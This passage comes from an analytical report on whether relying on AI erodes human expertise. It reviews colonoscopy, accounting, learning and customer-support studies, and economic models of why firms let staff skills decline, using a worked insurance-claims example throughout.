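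0.300/(1 + 0.300) = 23.1 percent.

The study therefore cannot rule out a fall from 28.3 to 23.1 percent, or about 5 percentage points, but it is evidence against a larger one. With the Polish odds ratio of 0.69, the Norwegian doctors' rate would have fallen to 21.4 percent, which is outside the interval.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 0.80 lies inside both intervals, and in Norway it would have meant a fall of just over 4 percentage points, to 24.0 percent. If both studies had measured the same thing, a difference this large between their results would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

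The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the statistical models in both studies allow for some doctors finding more growths than others, but apparently not for AI affecting some doctors more than others. In Norway, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 percent while another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, although the second doctor had only 47 examinations in the last phase. With results this varied, six doctors are too few to give much idea of how AI would affect others.

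### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by their last test. A loss of attention might disappear once doctors stop using the software.

It might also disappear partway through the last phase, in which the experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each. If their detection rate were 6 points lower for the first 50 examinations and then recovered completely, the average for the whole phase would be only 1.7 points lower, which the study would be very unlikely to detect.

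Pedersen and colleagues also argue that exposure to AI would have had a stronger effect in Poland because it was still going on. But experienced doctors in Norway had more exposure as measured by the number of examinations. They did about 181 each with AI, compared with about 39 each in the Polish data, not counting the excluded examinations. If skill faded in proportion to the number of AI-assisted examinations, the loss should have been larger in Norway.

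But the Norwegian doctors may have relied on the software very little. With AI, the experienced group found polyps in 26.7 percent of examinations, a slightly lower share than without it. Some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the software, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it, so the study may have been a weak test of what happens to doctors who trust such a tool.

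The Norwegian measure could also have hidden a loss of skill because it leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which AI helped doctors find mainly small adenomas. If doctors who rely on AI stop looking for these, a measure of larger polyps would miss much of the effect. The Norwegian measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size, whereas a laboratory confirms an adenoma by examining the tissue.

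In the Norwegian study, changes in why patients were examined would have lowered the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half of the small fall observed. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who came back for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4 percent in the first phase to 8.0 percent in the last. Doctors found a polyp in about half of these patients but in only a quarter of those who came with symptoms.

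Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over time could have affected the results. In Norway, examinations in the last phase took place on average almost ten months after those in the first, and ordinary practice during that time might have offset any loss of skill. In Poland, the change in workload could have made it look as if doctors had lost skill when they had not.

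Pedersen and colleagues report that in a third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline after the software came into use, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result "a reassuring signal". The study has a similar weakness, though, because doctors could have improved for other reasons during its three years.

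Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and treats the Polish finding as an early signal that needs further study. That seems right. The Norwegian result makes it less likely that a large, lasting loss is common. A small loss, or a larger one that lasts only while the AI is in use, would fit all three studies.

These doctors examined every patient themselves, so the studies may understate how much skill handlers lose in the long term when an autonomous system settles claims for them. But these handlers might be less prone to a short-term loss of attention, because they know they have to handle any claim the system could not settle.

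### Accountants who lost their software

The accounting firm studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a closer match to full delegation. For years, the firm had used software to keep its clients' accounts of fixed assets, such as machines and vehicles. The software did the work, and the accountants were supposed to understand and check its output.

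Most individual calculations of this kind are easy. If a client buys a van for 60,000 euros and spreads the cost evenly over five years, the accounts show an expense of 12,000 euros a year. If the client sells the van for 35,000 euros after two and a half years, its remaining value in the accounts is 30,000 euros, so the accountant records a gain of 5,000. It is harder to know which rule applies to each of thousands of assets with different histories, and to notice when a figure cannot be right.

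The firm withdrew the software during a reorganisation. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that the accountants could not complete the work without it, which caused serious problems for clients. According to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, the firm realised only then that its employees could no longer do core accounting tasks.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a cycle. The more the staff relied on the software, the more complacent they and the firm became. They paid less attention to the software's work, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. As their skill declined, they presumably had even more reason to rely on the software. The accountants and their managers could miss the decline because the software kept producing accounts.

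*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper by the same group (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), appears to describe the same case, although it calls the company an IT service firm. It treats the withdrawal of the software as what revealed the deskilling. If the firm had kept the software, it might never have noticed the deskilling or been harmed by it.

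The case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often. Researchers have less reason to write about a firm that turns off its software and carries on without trouble. The software was older than today's AI systems, but that matters little here, because the accountants would have lacked practice however the program reached its results.

A more serious problem is that nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the case does not show whether they lost their skills, never learned the work, or lost the colleagues who knew it well.

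### Forgetting and staff turnover

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their paramedics to separate the loss of skill among people who stay from the loss caused by departures. Both reduced what the companies retained from past experience, and turnover had about twice the effect of individual skill decay.

That study did not involve AI, and the ratio would differ in an occupation where people stay longer or forget faster. But the result is a reason not to attribute all of an organisation's decline to forgetting.

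Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers who each find 80 percent of the errors in the claims they check. Two years later, three have left, and their replacements find 50 percent. The seven who stayed have had less practice and now find 74 percent. If all ten check equally many claims, the team finds

(7 × 74 + 3 × 50)/10 = 66.8 percent

of the errors, a fall of 13.2 points. Forgetting accounts for 7 × 6/10, or 4.2 points, and turnover for 3 × 30/10, or 9.0 points.

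The colonoscopy studies followed the same doctors throughout, so they could detect only the first kind of loss. Budzyń and colleagues excluded doctors who had not worked in both periods, and Pedersen and colleagues included only those who completed all three phases. A hospital could therefore show no loss in such a study even if its best doctors had retired. The accounting firm learned what its staff could do as a group, but not how much any one accountant had forgotten.

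The insurer could find out by testing each reviewer every year and keeping the scores of those who leave. In the example, refresher training that fully restored the seven experienced reviewers' skills would raise the team's detection rate only from 66.8 to 71 percent. To get back to 80 percent, the insurer would also have to bring its three new reviewers up to the standard of the people they replaced.

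## Do newcomers still become experts?

The insurer's three new reviewers find half the errors in the claims they check, while the people they replaced found 80 percent. How far they catch up depends on what they learn at work, and the AI system now settles many of the claims their predecessors learned from. In most of the short experiments so far, people learned less from a task when AI could give them the answer. But people who asked the AI for explanations often did better, and customer-support agents seem to have learned from the tool that advised them.

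### What routine cases teach

A trainee claims handler might begin with vets' invoices for vaccinations, move on to claims for operations after a few months and handle her first disputed refusal a year later. Hundreds of simple claims show her what an ordinary invoice looks like, so she notices an odd price or date. When a senior colleague corrects her decisions, she learns which details matter. Once the simple steps take little thought, she can concentrate on a claim that combines several difficulties.

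People can improve quickly when they practise with feedback. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues, and showed them the solution after each puzzle. The 75 participants who used no AI improved from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects per minute in a session of about an hour. Claims handlers get slower feedback, because a customer may take a month to complain about a wrong refusal or may never complain.

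The effort of recalling facts, checking their own work and correcting mistakes can help people retain what they learn, according to Fan (2026) in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. AI can take over all three tasks.

### The argument about missing juniors

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Firms give routine work to AI because it is cheaper, juniors lose the practice that would have made them experts, and eventually too few people can check the AI. In their model, human expertise *S* changes at the rate

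*Ṡ* = *δT*ₑ^γ(*T*ₘ + *σT*ₛ)^(1−γ) − *dS*.

Here *T*ₑ is time spent on education, *T*ₘ time spent on routine work and *T*ₛ time spent on simulated practice. Both *σ* and *γ* are between 0 and 1, where *σ* measures how realistic the simulation is and *γ* measures how much theory matters compared with practice. The pace of learning is *δ*, and the rate at which expertise fades is *d*.

The formula multiplies education by practice, so nobody can become an expert from lectures alone. If *γ* is 0.5 and a trainee's routine work falls from 20 hours a week to 5, with no change in her education, in the long run she will have √(5/20), or half, of the expertise she would otherwise have had. If she spends the other 15 hours on simulated claims that teach her half as much as real ones, she has the equivalent of 12.5 hours of practice and reaches √(12.5/20), or 79 percent. Catalini and colleagues hope that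 AI will make such simulations good enough to replace much of the lost practice.

Catalini and colleagues assume the formula and do not test whether anyone's expertise follows it. The formula counts an hour on an easy claim the same as an hour on a hard one. A trainee who no longer processes vaccination claims might learn faster from more varied work, provided she can manage it without having done the easy claims first. The formula also leaves out anything she learns from the AI.

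### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, 26 per group, to work with or without an AI assistant. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

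The group with AI learned less without clearly saving time. It scored around 50 percent, compared with around 65 percent for the other group, according to The Decoder. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that anyone reviewing an AI system's code needs. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to learn the relevant concept to fix them.

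Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
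| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. But while the study randomly assigned access to the assistant, participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or quicker learners to begin with. The groups are also too small to show which way of working is best.

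Most of these programmers were new to Trio but not to their profession, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how working programmers learn a new tool, which may differ from how beginners learn to program. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study the library.

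### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with participants recruited online. The researchers randomly chose who could ask an AI assistant for help during practice. They then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems, with no penalty for skipping.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped, with AI / without |
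|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

In all three experiments, the assistant improved people's results while they had it, and they did worse than the others once it was gone.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people and excluded those who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could meet the practice requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed only 6 of the 191 people with AI but 43 of the 163 without it, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before practice began. The gap shrank to 6 points but was still statistically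 significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not, because the people who chose hints may have differed from those who chose answers. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for the people who never had it. Both groups had practised without AI help, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who choose not to use the assistant.

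Most adults learned fractions at school, so these experiments tested how well people used an old skill after practising it, more than whether they could learn a new one. The extra skipping also suggests that some people had become less willing to try, as may have happened to the Polish doctors on days without AI.

### The price of a hint

Wu and colleagues tried to influence how much people relied on AI by charging for it. They randomly assigned 124 people to solve puzzles without AI, with cheap AI hints or with more expensive ones. Each hint correctly revealed the position of one object and cost part of the participant's bonus. Everyone also solved puzzles without hints before and after this phase.

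Between the first and last phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive hints by 1.66 and the group with cheap hints by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if hints replace practice, but the evidence is weak, because even the largest difference, between no AI and cheap hints, was not statistically significant by the usual standard. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-hints group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

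People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they requested was not detectably related to improvement. Participants chose when to ask for hints and how many to request, so Wu and colleagues do not claim that thinking longer caused the improvement.

All these experiments concern AI-assisted work. The group with cheap hints still improved about two thirds as much as the group without AI, and people who had solved no puzzles during the middle phase would presumably have improved much less. When AI makes decisions autonomously, a newcomer gets no practice from them, so her learning could slow more than these results suggest, unless she spends the time on other cases that teach her as much.

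### Tutors that withhold the answer

In an experiment Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with an unrestricted AI tutor, with a guarded version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The unrestricted tutor raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its students did not do detectably worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

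This is better evidence that design matters than the comparisons in which people chose how to use AI. But the students who more than doubled their practice scores with the guarded tutor showed no clear advantage once they no longer had it.

Other experiments found that people learned more with AI. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant, and that this access raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who used it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Again, though, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

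In another experiment that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise expressing empathy while an AI system assessed and guided their attempts. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The participants did the work themselves, and the AI gave them feedback that a busy senior colleague might not have time to give. An insurer could use AI the same way, by having a trainee decide a claim before showing her what the system would have done.

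AI help may also have no lasting effect on skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it, but the researchers detected no loss or gain in skill afterwards.

### Customer-support agents during outages

The best workplace evidence that people can learn from AI comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions in online chats. When they received an AI tool that suggested replies, the agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

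New agents gained the most. Without the tool, they solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5, but with it they reached that rate in two months. Agents with the tool might have learned faster or just copied its good suggestions.

To find out which, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during outages, when the tool stopped giving suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it. After three months, they finished chats during outages noticeably faster than they had before getting the tool. The gain was larger among agents who had followed its suggestions more closely.

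Among the programmers, by contrast, those who relied most on the AI learned least. One reason for the difference may be that support agents who send a suggested reply see at once how the customer reacts, and may get a similar question an hour later, while programmers who paste in working code get no such lesson. The support agents' tool may also have replaced very little teaching. Before they had it, managers reviewed a few of each agent's chats a week and often told agents only that they were too slow.

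The outage results are less certain than the overall gain in productivity. They measure how long chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. The estimates are also noisy. Chats became an estimated 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working. Agents are unlikely to do better without the tool, so the chats during outages may have been easier.

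The agents still read every message and decided what to send, so the study concerns AI-assisted decisions. If the AI had answered customers on its own, the agents would not have seen the replies they seem to have learned from.

### Fewer beginners, or beginners who learn less

An occupation can run short of experts if employers hire fewer newcomers, even if those they hire learn as well as before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, although AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale.

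Remote work could explain part of this gap. Many jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, are also jobs people can do from home, and an employer may hire fewer beginners when no experienced colleague sits nearby to train them. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how often people do them remotely. If young people had lost ground only in the remote jobs, AI would probably not be the main cause. If they had lost as much ground in on-site jobs, remote work could not explain the gap.

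AI may also help beginners stay in a job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that fewer customer-support agents left after their company introduced an AI tool, and the drop was mainly among newer agents. The researchers could not see how many people the company hired, and they point out that a firm might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by replacing them with AI.

Newcomers who do get a job can also learn less. Interviews with junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest how. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a particular piece of code, because AI answered such questions. They still asked about the company's rules and the design of its systems. Most thought they learned less deeply than they would have through reading and trial and error. These are impressions, not test results. Seniors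 who get fewer basic questions might also have more time for difficult ones.

Hiring fewer trainees and training them less well have effects that multiply. Suppose an insurer used to hire 20 trainees a year and half became capable reviewers, giving it 10. Halving the number hired would cut that to 5, and so would halving the share who succeed. If both happened, it would get only 2 or 3. Measuring the full loss takes both payroll data, which would show the fall in hiring, and tests of the remaining trainees, which would show the weaker learning. The two problems also need different remedies, because better training doesn't help people who were never hired.

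### From one hour to several years

The experiments in which people lost access to an AI assistant support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who can get an answer without working it out often learn less from that task or put less effort into the next one. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes and Shen and Tamkin's about an hour, and both studies tested people straight afterwards. An immediate test cannot distinguish missing knowledge from a brief loss of motivation that might be gone the next day. Trattner therefore recommends testing people after a delay, on problems they have not seen before.

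Few studies have followed people for longer. Fan reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and that those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Trattner cites a 30-month study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students began to use AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so the result depends on the assumption that their scores would otherwise have changed like those of students who had not yet started.

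These results make it less likely that the harm disappears within hours, but they concern students, not trainees in a job. Over several years at work, a small difference could grow if later skills build on earlier ones. Suppose a difficult claim requires understanding three separate ideas. A trainee with a 65 percent chance of understanding each one will understand all three 27 percent of the time, assuming the chances are independent. With a 50 percent chance for each, that falls to 12.5 percent.

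The difference could also shrink, because a job offers more than one chance to learn the same thing. Shen and Tamkin's participants had no reason to think about Trio again after the quiz. A programmer who used it every week would keep running into the same errors and eventually understand them, unless she passed each one to the AI.

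## Why might a well-run firm let its expertise decline?

The accounting firm that gave up its software found out too late what its staff could no longer do. Three economic models from 2026 suggest that managers may accept such a loss even when they see it coming. The savings from AI arrive at once, while the harm from lost expertise comes years later, if at all, and may fall on someone else. These results follow from the models' assumptions and are not measurements of how much skill any real firm has lost.

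### Output rises, then falls

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a manager who decides how heavily she uses AI. Her output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*,

and her skill changes at the rate

*κ*[*S̄*(1 − *u*) − *S*].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | How heavily she uses AI, from 0 to 1, or roughly the share of her work she delegates | 0.5 |
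| *S* | Her current skill, which equals her output without AI | 1 at the start |
| *S̄* | The highest skill she can reach | 1 |
| *α* | What AI contributes whoever uses it | 0.8 |
| *β* | How much more AI contributes when its user is more skilled | 0.5 |
| *γ* | How quickly the gain shrinks as she delegates more, because the easiest tasks go first | 0.4 |
| *κ* | How fast she learns and forgets | 0.3 a year |

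The first term in the output formula is her own work, and the second is her work with AI. She learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets in proportion to those she delegates. If *u* stays constant, her skill settles at *S̄*(1 − *u*), so a worker who delegates half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

Suppose a claims handler at full skill starts to delegate half her work. Her output is at first

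0.5 × 1 + (0.8 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 1.05,

or 5 percent more than without AI. Once her skill has halved, it is

0.5 × 0.5 + (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.675.

Her output drops below its old level after just under six months, so an insurer that evaluated the tool after three months would report a success. Her skill takes 2.3 years to fall halfway to its eventual level. If she then stopped using the AI, she would need another 2.3 years to regain half of what she had lost.

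This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. A manager who looked ahead would not adopt this tool at all. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, all the handler's future output is worth 10 without AI and only 7.7 if the handler delegates half her work.

A manager who cared only about today's output would adopt the tool and start by delegating 37.5 percent of the work, which gives the highest output while the handler is fully skilled. As the handler's skill fell, the AI would become better relative to the handler, and the manager would delegate more. Eventually the AI would do all the work and output would be 0.4, even though the manager had made the best choice for each day's output.

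### Why a foresighted manager may still adopt

Foresight is enough to prevent the loss in that example only because the tool is not very useful. Suppose instead that *α*, *β* and *γ* are all 1, so that AI adds as much to a novice's output as to an expert's. For *β* = 1, Caosun and Aral show that the manager's best choice is

*u* = [*α* − *κS̄*/(*δ* + *κ*)]/(2*γ*),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Here *δ* is the rate at which she discounts the future, and *κS̄*/(*δ* + *κ*) is the future cost of lost practice. With a discount rate of 0.10, that cost is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so she delegates (1 − 0.75)/2 = 12.5 percent of the work. With a rate of 0.33, the cost looks smaller to her, at 0.48, and she delegates 26 percent. Caosun and Aral use the first rate for a worker planning a ten-year career and the second for a manager who expects to stay three years.

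| | No AI | Ten-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share delegated | 0 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Value of all future output, discounted at 10% a year | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The person with the ten-year horizon knows that output will eventually be about 2 percent lower than without AI. She adopts the tool anyway, because almost seven years of higher output are worth more to her than the later loss. If the worker makes this choice for herself, nobody has wronged her.

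The manager with the three-year horizon delegates twice as much and leaves before output falls below its old level. The worker stays, and over her ten-year horizon she would have been better off without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the "augmentation trap". The loss in this example is only 0.3 percent of the total, but it grows if her skill also has value to her outside the firm, for instance in finding another job. In the model, her welfare is her output plus any value she places on the skill itself, and does not include wages.

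As one remedy, Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how skilled her staff are several years later, much as some companies defer executives' share awards. Telling managers about deskilling would help less, because the managers in the model already know about it.

Beginners fare worse in the model when *β* is well below 1, meaning that the tool largely replaces skill. A novice then gains most from AI, uses it most and practises least, so she needs it even more the following year. In one example where people learn slowly, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. This threshold is higher when managers plan over a shorter period. A trainee claims handler could therefore lose her skill or reach her full potential, depending on how soon her employer gave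 her the tool.

The model mainly describes a worker who uses AI for part of her job, which is closer to AI-assisted than to autonomous decision-making. It also assumes that the tool's quality and the way people use it stay fixed. Caosun and Aral point out that workers often check a new system carefully but later accept its output passively, so a tool that helps in its first year might become harmful even if the software stays the same.

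### Which workers the firm keeps in practice

The AI in Caosun and Aral's model never breaks down. Singh and colleagues study an AI system that works alone and needs a person to take over when it fails, which is closer to AI making decisions on its own. They separate its capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A system that assesses nearly all vets' invoices correctly but is offline one day in five has high capability and low reliability.

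The firm decides how much to involve each worker in tasks that the AI does better. Involving her lowers output today but helps her learn, and if the firm leaves her out, she loses skill. In the model, she learns fastest when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails, because she needs both a good example to follow and chances to do the task herself.

To keep her skill constant, the firm must involve her in a share of the work equal to

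*h* = *e*/(*e* + *lf*),

where *e* is the speed at which skill erodes, *l* is the speed of learning and *f* is the probability that the AI fails. With *e* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations, the share is 75 percent if the AI fails 20 percent of the time and 97 percent if it fails 2 percent of the time. This is Bainbridge's irony in a formula. The more reliable the AI becomes, the more it costs the firm to keep people skilled and the less often it needs them.

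If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm chooses a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. It involves the least skilled most, because they have the most room to improve and are cheaper to employ. The target depends on how often the firm expects the AI to fail, not on how well the AI performs when it works, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI fails.

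Worker mobility can reverse this pattern. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they compete for staff by offering jobs in which people learn. Practice then tends to go to workers who are almost as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and further improvement is worth more to them on the labour market. An insurer with strong competitors might therefore give practice to its better handlers and leave its trainees to watch the system. Firms also involve these stronger workers more when the AI is more capable, because the workers then have more to learn.

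Competition can also reduce training. When workers pay little attention to what a job will teach them, firms that might lose staff to a rival train them less than a single employer would, because the rival may get the benefit. In one numerical example with two identical firms, the firm that fully involves its workers in the first period earns 7.465 per worker, while the firm that involves nobody earns 7.732 because it later employs people its rival trained.

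These results come from a model with two periods and a simple wage rule. The main results also held in a numerical extension where firms could offer bonuses. Nobody has yet tested whether real firms shift practice towards their better staff when workers become more mobile.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan consider people who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The model does not depend on whether a person or an AI system made the original decision, so it could describe an insurer's staff who review autonomous decisions with a second AI system.

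They measure performance with the sensitivity index, *d*′, which shows how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones. Its square is the sum of three sources of evidence:

*d*′² = *b* + *K* + *G*,

where *b* is what an untrained person would notice, *K* is what trained skill adds and *G* is what the checker adds. When the checker fails, *G* falls to zero. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, they find a share Φ(*d*′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value.

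Extra skill is worth much less when the checker is strong. Suppose *b* is 0.25 and *K* is 2.46. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), one more unit of skill raises detection from 72 to 79 percent. With a strong one (*G* = 16), it raises detection from 99.6 to 99.7 percent. If training costs the same in both cases, an organisation will buy less of it when it has the strong checker.

In the simulation, 15 percent of trained skill fades each period, and the organisation can replace it through training or by letting people do some routine work by hand. The table shows what the organisation chooses with each of three checkers. Each case starts after the checker has worked for a long time.

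| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated from invented parameters, not observed in any real organisation. While the checker works, reviewers with the strong one find 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent for those with the weak one. When the checker first fails, reviewers who had the strong one find only 21.5 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for those who had the weak one. People with no specific training would find about 13 percent. The organisation starts to rebuild its skills as soon as the checker fails, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

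The organisation with the strong checker has not been careless. It pays for all the damage its missed errors cause, and it misses fewer of them over the long run, counting periods when the checker is out of service (8.8 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weak checker). It does worse only during those failures, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent. The simulated checkers are out of service a fifth of the time, which would be a lot for commercial software. If failures were rarer, the organisation would presumably keep even less skill.

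Gan and Gan's result depends on the checker and the reviewers supplying the same kind of evidence, so that one can replace the other. In their model, this holds if reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3 percent of sound cases, or if untrained people with the checker would find at least half the errors. But a program that highlights unusual items on an invoice may be useful only to someone who knows why they are unusual, so an insurer that bought it might have reason to train its staff more.

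In Singh and colleagues' model, people contribute only as a fallback when the AI is off, so improving the AI's performance while it is on gives a firm without competitors no reason to cut their practice. Gan and Gan's reviewers are useful all the time, and a better checker substitutes for part of their everyday work. Reviewers who add something to each case may therefore lose more practice after an upgrade than staff kept only for emergencies.

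### When other people bear the harm

Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from the errors it misses. It pays the full cost of training but gets less than a third of the benefit. With the medium checker, it keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, the organisation's reviewers find 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

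An insurer that bore 200 euros of a 1,000-euro loss would have an even smaller share, 20 percent. In the simulation, an organisation gives up training entirely if its share is below 3.4 percent. That threshold would be 6.1 percent if failures were as frequent on average but did not come in long runs, because skill is less useful when failures are short.

Making the organisation liable for all the harm would remove this reason to neglect training, but not the others. The organisation with the strong checker already pays for all the harm, and it still finds only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker fails.

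Firms also lack a reason to pay for skills that workers will use elsewhere. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where people learn from entry-level tasks and later become managers. Each firm ignores its own small effect on how much the workforce learns, so together firms automate too many of these tasks. When there is a lot to learn on the job, the economy can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning state. Firms earn about the same profit in both, so they have little reason to prefer the high-learning state, and workers bear almost all the loss from the low-learning one.

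Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. They argue against a general tax on the technology because managers also use it to create tasks that beginners can learn from.

A long delay makes all these costs easier to ignore. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In its main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior people. The loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. These dates are not reliable forecasts, because Catrinescu assumed the pace of AI adoption and had no measurements for some other quantities. But a manager in 2026 who plans three years ahead would have no financial reason to act on losses that far away.

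### Does delegation really displace practice?

Each of the three main models assumes that people lose skill when AI does work they used to do, unless the firm keeps them involved or trains them. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model rules out AI that builds skill. Their model also leaves out new skills people may gain, as when a programmer who writes less code gets better at designing whole systems.

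The assumption is doubtful for AI-assisted decisions. The customer-support agents seemed to learn from the replies their tool suggested, and students whose AI tutor gave only hints did about as well in their exam as students without AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites further cases in education where AI helped people learn, particularly by giving personalised examples.

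In Aouad and colleagues' model, skill depends on effort, so AI reduces skill by leading people to try less. Trying less can also lower output directly, even if nobody has forgotten anything. If an AI system becomes better at a task but fails as often as before, people may relax so much that the work they leave undone during failures outweighs the improvement. This would look like deskilling to a manager who saw only the output.

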